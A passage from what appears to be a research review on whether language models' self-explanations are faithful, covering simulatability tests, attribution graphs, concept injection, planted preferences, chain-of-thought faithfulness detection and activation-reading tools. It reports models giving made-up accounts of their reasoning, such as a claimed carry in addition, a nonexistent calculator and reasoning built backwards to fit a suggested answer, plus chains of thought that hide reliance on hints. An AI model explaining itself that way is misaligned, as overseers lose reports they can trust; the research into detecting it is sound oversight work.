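The models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which the paper takes as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But the other model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit, even though that model had no access to the internals of the model that made the decision. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for that decision.

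*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for simulatability, addresses this problem by testing predictions on cases that differ systematically from the ones the reader has studied, so that she can't interpolate between known cases. For the clock-driven frog, such a test would need boards where cars arrive off schedule.

A low score can be misleading too. An explanation may be faithful but too detailed for the reader to use, like a printout of the network's weights. The reader may also know enough to predict the behaviour without it. And if the model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can predict it perfectly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that faithfulness tests should account for this randomness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates its effect for two models. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer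 would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall for both models.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), is much less encouraging. The researchers asked seven models what would have changed their decisions. For example, a model that rates a patient as high risk might answer that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. The three datasets were small and contained every combination of values for two to four features, so the researchers could find exactly where each model's decision changed.

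When asked for any edit that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always succeeded, but often through extreme changes. To get a house above $1.5 million, for example, o3 proposed the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the share of edits that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36% on the income data. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of the proposals were the smallest edit that would work.

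Difficulty measuring distance can't explain this, because o3 identified the nearest of four candidates every time in a separate test. Unstable decisions can't explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In the 30 reasoning texts that Mayne and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own behaviour and often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

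These results are compatible with the positive ones. An explanation that cites a person's education can help a reader predict the decision for someone with a doctorate, even if the model cannot identify which level of education would change the decision. For the doctor's question about blood pressure, being able to identify the level that would change the decision matters more.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

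Medical records and house prices are tidy compared with ordinary conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced a system called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and investigates it with experiments:

1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question that defines each one.
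3. An agent that uses the same model edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and the researchers discard weak investigations.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

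The researchers build claims only from the measured effects, without assuming the agent's written conclusion is correct. One such claim is "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 points". A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. The false claims are fairly hard to spot because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing. After the researchers removed vague causes, effects that didn't recur and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

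A predictor model then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In the baseline condition it has nothing else. In the other conditions it can make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations;
- an NLA, which describes single activations in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into separate features with short labels.

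The score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
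| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also ran variations with Opus 4.8 as the predictor. They changed the number of tool calls and activations, let another model optimise the prompts overnight, and tested Qwen3-8B as the target, but found no benefit. Restoring the claims they had filtered out made no difference either.

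The tools influenced the predictors. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often concluded that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

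In one failure, on a tool-using task, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for its fame and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had narrowly favoured the right answer.

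The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing the prompt would run the experiment they were meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods such as steering. It also doesn't show whether the tools failed because activations lack the necessary information or because the tools don't extract it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. In their test, a judge used an NLA's description to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training, but further training and several changes to the NLA's design didn't help.

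Some researchers defend such tools as a source of hypotheses to test later. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the same cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, all of which had already attracted researchers' interest, but it suggests that choosing between hypotheses may often be harder than generating them.

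A description can also support good predictions when much of it is wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a judge predict from an NLA's text alone whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 82.7% on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally, although the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the NLA's claims about it. This result is compatible with CHIVE's because the judge did not have the source text. The descriptions contain useful information, but a predictor that has the conversation may be able to get the same information from it.

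### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. The improvement also carried over to planted hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't.

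This improvement does not seem to come from self-knowledge. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same data to predict themselves and each other, neither was better at predicting itself. In the medical and income cases, by contrast, models' own explanations had a small advantage.

When the researchers instead trained the models to write full explanations, the explanations helped the weakest readers predict behaviour but misled the strongest. Explanations from the untrained models had helped none of the five readers. The strongest readers could already predict well from the conversation, and the trained models gave them confident, specific and often wrong statements about what would change the behaviour. A simulatability score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and a score obtained with a weak reader may not hold for a strong one.

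Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the positive ones because they studied odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. The reasons a sensible observer would give are likely to be less useful for predicting such behaviour. For example, when Qwen3-8B chose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and gave the show's popularity as a reason in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

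*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the CHIVE method to produce training data from a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

### Agents that act over many steps

Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on simulated agent tasks, in which a second model plays the user, supplies the results of tool calls, and leads the target through a scenario of several turns. They cut each transcript before every response by the target and treated each piece as a separate prompt. This produced 1,196 claims for Qwen3-8B and 580 for Qwen3.5-397B. The models trained mostly on ordinary conversations again came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

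Each of these claims is only about the agent's next response, with everything before it held fixed except the edit. In a real run, a different third step could change what the agent encounters at the fourth, and small prediction errors add up. If a reader predicts each of the frog's moves correctly 95% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will get all of the next 20 moves right only 36% of the time. But to decide whether to let the agent continue, she may only need to predict whether the frog will reach the other side, and a test could measure that directly.

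## Comparing self-explanations with internal mechanisms

An explanation can let a reader predict everything a model does and still be wrong about how the model does it. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 plus 9 makes 15, carry the 1, and 3 plus 5 plus 1 makes 9.

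The researchers also traced part of the computation behind the answer and found two paths running in parallel:

- A rough path estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92.
- A precise path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, much as people use a memorised addition table, which gave a sum ending in 5.

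The two results together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as its explanation states, but the traced paths contain no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits.

Tests on inputs and outputs would miss this mistake. If the question were 36 plus 58, the answer and the explanation would presumably both change to fit, and a reader who believed the explanation would predict every sum correctly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It imitates the explanations in its training text, so it describes how people add.

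### What an attribution graph can establish

The two paths come from an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a computation influence which others on one particular prompt. Building one takes four steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement model, which approximates the original using features. These are units that often respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
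2. They run the prompt and add correction terms wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences other features and the output, and discard the weak influences.
4. They group related features by hand and label each group.

The method loses some information. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the labels are rough. The method also copies, without explaining, the original model's attention patterns, which determine what each position takes from earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

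The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or replacing features in the original model. In one test, the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The graph included the same "6 plus 9" feature as the graph for the sum, apparently because volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped in a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label correctly describes what the feature does.

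A graph is much weaker evidence that something is absent than that it is present. The missing carry could be hidden in the correction terms, although the two paths are enough to produce 95 without it. The same problem came up when the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

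The researchers learned more when they told the model that someone had already worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written reasoning changed to reach that answer instead. Both experiments, one inside the network and one on its prompt, indicate that the model built its reasoning to fit the suggested answer. The graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, since that depends on attention. The researchers also started with a clear hypothesis, which someone auditing an unfamiliar behaviour often wouldn't have.

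### Injecting a known concept

Tracing a mechanism and then comparing it with a self-explanation is slow, and the trace may be incomplete. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed. The technique, concept injection, is a form of steering:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, and record its activation just before it responds. Subtract the average activation for other words. The result is a vector that represents the word.
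2. Explain to the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.
4. Count a hit if the model reports an injected thought and names the right concept, provided that it reports the thought before it writes the word.
5. Run the same prompt without the vector to count false alarms.

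The condition in step 4 matters because steering makes a model more likely to mention the concept. A model that had already written about bread could work out from its own text that someone had injected "bread".

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20% of trials. It had no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so lucky guessing does not explain the hits. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, its responses suggested any awareness in just 2 of 50 trials.

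Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply push the model towards "yes" by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Random vectors also had some effect, but they had to be larger, and the model noticed only 9 in 100. The concepts it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", formed no clear pattern. A model may thus detect that something has changed and confabulate what it was. Even when the model is right, the experiment checks only the detection and the named concept. Any further description, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", could be invented.

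In another experiment, closer to an ordinary request for an explanation, Lindsey forced the model to respond to a sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations from before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's claim of intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but the reason it gave was false.

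Several groups have since repeated the injection experiment. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate hit rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant, which suggests that this ability comes largely from training after the initial training on text.

A model's self-reports can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied in its written answers that a concept had been injected, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded towards the last layer. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the injected concept and the one recovered from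 the model, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Identifying nine equally likely concepts perfectly would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so even the better prompt yielded only about a third of the possible information.

Researchers can also train models to report concepts injected into their activations. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to identify briefly injected concepts, including ones it had not seen in training. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained a larger model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. These results show that models can learn to report injections, but not that they do so without training.

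### Asking for planted preferences

An injected vector is an artificial disturbance, but people more often want to know how a model weighs its options. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have preferences they had picked at random, so they knew the correct answers to this question in advance.

The preferences belonged to 100 imaginary choosers. Macbeth, for example, shopped for condos, and each condo had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A chooser gave each attribute i a weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and picked the option with the higher score:

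score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose there were only two attributes, with weights of 80 for high ceilings and −40 for walkability. A condo with values of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 56 − 12 = 44. One with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 16 − 36 = −20, so Macbeth takes the first.

The models learned from 50 choices per chooser, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights behind those choices. Plunkett and colleagues had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were actually using. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't look back at their own choices. The models couldn't rely on common sense either, since a chooser such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

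| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, while a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The training also made the models more accurate at reporting preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

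This is some of the best evidence that a self-explanation can be informative about causes, because the researchers knew the preference weights that determined the models' choices. It doesn't show how the models produced their self-explanations, though. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning a preference could also have taught the models to state it, without any access to the decision process. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for a lasting bias, as long as the statement is accurate. It matters more for explaining a single decision, because a model that only reports its usual weights won't mention a stray hint in the prompt that changed its choice of condo.

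### Privileged access

There is little reason to ask a model to explain itself if any capable observer could give the same explanation. A model has privileged access if it can explain itself better than another model can explain it from the same outside evidence. In the tests of how well explanations predict behaviour, this advantage was small or absent.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked for privileged access at a deeper level, by training models to answer questions about a target model's internals. They asked three kinds of question:

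- What kind of text activates a given feature? If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- How does the output change if researchers replace an activation? They might run "Paris is the capital of", for example, and swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of".
- How does the answer change if researchers delete part of the prompt, such as a hint?

For the first question, the explainer receives the feature's vector in place of a word in its prompt and is trained to reproduce a reference description. The main experiments compared several explainers, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. Another model rated how well each description matched the reference. The researchers also gave the explainers whole activations, which were not in their training data, and measured how well each description predicted the text on which the vector would be active.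 Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with reference | Prediction for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with prior practice at converting activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer: copy the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
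| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained itself much better than the larger Llama or the unrelated Qwen model explained it. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for their other two questions. Training the model on itself also used data efficiently. With 0.8% of the training data, it matched the method of copying descriptions.

However, Llama 3 8B did just as well, so the explainer did not have to be the same model. Similarity between the two models' activations seems to be what matters. The 70B model has longer activations, so it needs a conversion step. Training that step in advance raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from converting the activations and not from explaining a different model.

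In 2025, Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model qualifies only if its reports are more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. According to Lindsey, they found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

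The reference descriptions are also imperfect, because software wrote them. On features held out from training, they predicted activity slightly less well (a correlation of 0.433) than the trained explainer's own descriptions (0.451). At these correlations, even a good description leaves most of a feature's activity unexplained.

### Introspection or a general alarm

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about introspection too quickly. It set two conditions for counting a model's report as introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which is a form of privileged access. The report must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that its answer was a guess. Ordinary tasks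 don't require second-order computation. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its activations, but nobody takes that as evidence that it examines them.

Some published experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model examples of each group, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could sort the new sentences about as well as the model, or better, using only the model's vectors for the input words before any layer had processed them. In a related version, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels that defined the groups, so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

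An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could report how strongly it held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it with "Rome". The model had to place its own belief in one of three classes. Llama 3 70B was right about the true belief 46% of the time, less often than a classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome", which was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% for the model and 57% for the classifier.

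Concept injection meets the first condition because the vector does not appear in the prompt. The objection is that "researchers changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was "obsessed with" a concept but did not change its activations.

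Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern of real detections with very few false alarms, but they also reported an injected thought on many gaslight trials. When the researchers offered three answers (no intervention, a change to the prompt, or a change to the activations), Llama scored near chance and mostly chose the activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced the original result, also failed this test.

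A model that reports an injection on a gaslight trial is right that something pushed it towards the concept but wrong about the cause, so its report is only partly faithful. Such a report can still be useful to someone who checks it, but not to someone who takes its wording literally.

Macar and colleagues give the best answer to this criticism. They found that detection does not reduce to a single linear confound, such as a direction in the activations that makes "yes" more likely. Singh and colleagues themselves cite this work as a first step towards evidence about the mechanism. The finding rules out some of the simplest explanations, but it does not by itself show that a model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

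Lindsey's own results offer partial support as well. In another experiment, the models had to copy a sentence and name the word they were "thinking" about while the researcher injected the concept of an unrelated word over that sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so they could keep the injected concept apart from the text when asked about each. Detecting an unexpected change and naming its source is harder. Lindsey also suggests an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

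Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. They tested only models with downloadable weights, not the Claude models in the original study, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two interventions. They add that even a perfect score would not prove second-order computation, because a model could achieve one with a simple rule that outputs the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too high.

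They make a similar point about the other studies. They attribute the advantage that Li and colleagues found to the architecture, since a model already works with its own kind of activations and any other model has to translate them. They call the planted-preference study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but accept that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves. An outsider could also estimate the preference weights by watching the models' choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

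### Internal trajectories and written reasoning

The studies so far mostly compare one short report with one internal fact. A chain of thought is longer, and its relation to the computation may change as the text goes on. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to recognise unfaithful reasoning by the path that activations take through the layers and through the text. Their system, VERITAS, works as follows:

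1. Feed a question and its finished chain of thought to a model, and record the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. Divide the text into five equal parts and average the activations in each part, layer by layer.
2. Relate each layer's activations to words with the Jacobian lens. This measures how a small change at one layer would change the last layer, averaged over ordinary text, and so which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce.
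3. Take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Keep the words that best match the difference as "anchors". They include "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. For a new chain of thought, measure how strongly each anchor is present, at which layers and in which parts of the text, and how this changes from one to the next.
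5. Train a simple classifier to predict from these measurements whether the text is faithful.

The faithfulness labels came from two existing collections. BonaFide contains 1,016 chains of thought that ended in the wrong answer suggested by a misleading hint. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and 87.5% of the chains do not. FaithCoT-Bench contributed another 1,304 chains in four sets, which expert annotators had labelled over several rounds.

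Because the labels are uneven, Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful texts and accuracy on unfaithful ones. Labeling every text unfaithful would be correct for 87.5% of BonaFide but would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model judges the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
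| A classifier reads one activation at the end | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS did best on BonaFide (0.85 and 0.88) and worst on a set of biomedical questions (0.64 and 0.62). These scores are probably a little high, because the researchers report the combination of measurements that did best.

The larger problem is that, in most cases, the system examined activations from a model that had not written the reasoning being tested. Ten models wrote the texts in BonaFide, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues ran all of these texts through Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. If GPT-4o-mini settled on an answer before writing its reasons, Qwen's activations could reflect this only through evidence in the text.

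In BonaFide, whether a chain of thought is labelled faithful depends on whether its words acknowledge the hint, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that the reading model has just encountered such an acknowledgement. A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept between 81% and 89% of its accuracy when the researchers applied it to Qwen's, as we would expect if it had learned about the texts, which were the same for both models. The annotators' strong agreement on FaithCoT-Bench shows that they applied a common standard, but not that the standard matches what happened inside the models that wrote the texts.

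VERITAS may therefore be useful for screening written reasoning, and it did much better than the small judges. To test whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different internal paths, researchers would have to record the activations of the model that writes the text as it writes. They would also need labels that don't depend on the wording, which they could get, for example, by measuring how much a hint changed the answer and whether its influence passed through the written steps.

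## Models that turn activations into text

A language model can take an activation as input because it already receives words as numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Within one model, embeddings and activations have the same length, so an activation from a middle layer can take the place of an embedding.

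Suppose a language model plays *Frogger* from a written description of the board, and a researcher wants to know what one of its activations holds. She can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the board and save the activation at one layer, at the last token before the model names its move.
2. Give a second copy of the model, the verbalizer, a prompt such as "Here is a vector: ?. Describe what it contains."
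3. Overwrite the embedding of the question mark, which is only a placeholder, with the saved activation.
4. Let the copy continue the text in the usual way.

The copy never receives the board, so if it writes "a car is coming from the right", it either got this from the activation or guessed it. Much of the research on verbalizers is about how to tell which.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use the copy without further training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, call such methods brittle, because activations from a middle layer follow a different pattern from the embeddings the copy normally receives. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared several methods by having them answer questions about short texts using only the final activation. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE 0.12,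 while trained verbalizers scored above 0.4. Even a fluent description from an untrained copy may depend little on the activation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the injected activation.

### Questions with known answers

Training the copy requires activations paired with correct statements about them, which researchers don't have. Pan and colleagues get around this by deciding in advance what an activation should contain. They put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and the model answers "It be blue, matey". Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions about the instruction and answers to them. One answer, for example, is that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The verbalizer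 learns to produce the answer from the activations and the question. The dataset has 16,732 examples built from goals, personas and pieces of information.

If the verbalizer always received the activations over the word "pirate", it could learn to read off that word and nothing else, so for part of the data, Pan and colleagues supply only the activations over the question about the sky. These can still contain information about the pirate, because attention lets later positions take in information from earlier ones.

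In one test, a model followed a hidden instruction to play one of 25 scientists while it answered everyday requests. The verbalizer identified the scientist from the activations over the user's messages 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole visible conversation. So the activations contained information that the visible conversation didn't show, although the hidden instruction in the prompt had stated it explicitly.

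The answers in this training data describe the instruction, and nobody has checked them against the activation. Pan and colleagues noticed that the model didn't always follow its instruction, and they reworded the prompts or had a stronger model write the responses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem. They think many of the questions are about details that are hard to retrieve from the activations. When the detail isn't there, the model being trained can only get a good training score by guessing well.

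Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training so that a verbalizer could answer any question about any activation. Their activation oracles learn from about a million examples of three kinds:

- the LatentQA questions about instructions;
- seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive;
- a prediction task, in which the oracle receives the activations over up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them.

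The third kind needs no labels, so it can come from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activation enters the copy. They add it to the placeholder's numbers at an early layer instead of replacing them:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the copy's own activation vector at the placeholder, v is the activation vector from the target, and the bars stand for a vector's magnitude. If h has magnitude 10 and v has magnitude 200, the formula shrinks v to magnitude 10 before adding it. This rescaling lets an oracle handle activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations, without separate tuning.

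The hardest test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. The word didn't appear in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it.

It was still wrong about four times out of five, and it gave no sign of which answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say they didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little information. Repeating the question helps identify correct answers. On a secret-word task where an oracle was right 46.6% of the time, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight of them agreed. The words they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases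 produced one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, got better results by listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one, but an auditor will rarely have such a list for an unfamiliar model.

### Leading questions

A question about an activation can also help the oracle guess the answer without using the activation. If a researcher asks "Is the frog avoiding a car?", the oracle can answer yes because frogs in this game usually are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point about asking whether a model took its user to be Russian. They give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

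They trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" are about the same behaviour, but the second suggests an answer. They also asked an oracle to explain a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave a confident theory about how memorable a brand name was, which was unrelated to the request.

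An oracle that guesses can also pick up information that its answers don't show. Bauer and colleagues report that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When they asked one whether a model was telling its user what the user wanted to hear, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the oracle usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct (AUROC 0.83). For example, if that probability were 30% in the true cases and 10% in the false ones, the oracle would answer "No" every time, but the probability would separate the cases perfectly.

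### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles can learn only from cases where researchers know or assume the right answer. The NLA, published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in May 2026, is instead trained by testing whether the activation can be reconstructed from the text, which works for any activation. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, and the target stays unchanged. The verbalizer's prompt is a request for four or five short passages about a vector, with no question about any particular subject. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder in that prompt. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a final learned step converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

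Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense:

1. Cut texts off at random points and save the target's activation at each cut, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read each shortened text and list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

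Reinforcement learning then takes over, and the summaries are no longer needed:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description.
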